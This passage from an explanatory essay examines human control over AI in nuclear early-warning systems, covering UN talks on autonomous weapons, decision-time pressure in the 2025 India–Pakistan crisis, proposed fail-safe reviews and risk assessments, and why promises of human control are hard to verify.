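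Diplomats have been more specific about autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report on their discussions says that to control such a weapon, a person needs enough information about it and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit its targets and area of use, change its mission and switch it off. Nobody has agreed a similar list for warning systems, but one might require that an operator can see each sensor's report and reject a detection. The discussions on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest talks ended with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028.

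Nuclear-armed states have reasons to leave the earlier steps to national practice. They keep the details of their warning systems secret, and they expect AI to improve detection. Su and colleagues add that these states want to be able to respond at machine speed. A strict rule would also prohibit automation they have relied on for decades.

Some countries without nuclear weapons have resisted for a different reason, fearing that endorsing human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their objections led the United States to leave a sentence on the subject out of a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to support.

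A promise that a person will decide also means less when that person has almost no time to do so. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A leader with so little time could have full authority over the decision and still have to accept whatever the warning system reported.

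### Proposals to close the gap

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants governments to extend fail-safe reviews to AI. The United States has carried out one such review, which Su and colleagues date to 2022. NTI argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. A useful review team would need experts in both AI and nuclear operations because, NTI warns, the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

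The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard risk assessment that officials would complete when considering AI for nuclear systems. STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains nuclear warheads would write it. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. They would measure how often a model invents information on data like the data it would handle in service, because public tests may not predict its performance on secret material. They would also test how operators respond to the software and how well it resists attack. The standards would be stricter for early warning than for uses such as modelling how warheads age.

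The memo also recommends giving DARPA and the chief AI office a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that approves requirements and trade-offs for the American arsenal. Someone responsible for testing AI would then be present when officials decided what to buy.

The two proposals would work best together. The risk assessment specifies what to measure, but STRATCOM would help grade systems it wants to use. Independent reviewers could check those grades, though they would need access to classified test results. Neither proposal would limit any other country.

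Su and colleagues suggest that governments identify the features of AI they find most destabilising, discuss the dangers of launching on warnings that depend on AI, and improve their crisis hotlines. They also suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which would be relatively easy to accept because nobody is thought to have one in service. But the ban would cover only the weapons, so it would do nothing about false warnings. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

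### Could anyone check that a country kept its promise?

Although inspectors can count missiles, they have no way to count how often an officer thought carefully before pressing a button. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that experts from both sides can confirm. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the Soviet Union had to give up one type of missile but could keep another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

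AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their results, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect inspection of the software would not show whether operators questioned its output or approved everything within seconds. Engineers could also install a different version after the inspectors left. A country that let a rival inspect its warning software would also reveal which signals the software ignores.

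Political conditions also make it unlikely that the United States and Russia will soon agree on inspections of secret software. New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though both countries know how to count warheads.

This objection is strong against a treaty in which each side accepts a restriction only because the other does. It is weaker against fail-safe reviews and better testing, because a country benefits from reducing its own false alarms whether or not its rivals do the same. The United States separated its test computer from its live warning system after 1979 without waiting for any Soviet promise.

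Some human checks take time, so a government that believes its rival has removed them to act faster may want to remove its own. It can't inspect the rival's system to find out. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Governments could start by publishing which steps in their warning chains require a person's approval and what evidence that person must see. Rivals could not fully verify such a statement, but they could compare it with what officers say in talks and do in exercises, which they could not do with an undefined promise of "human control".
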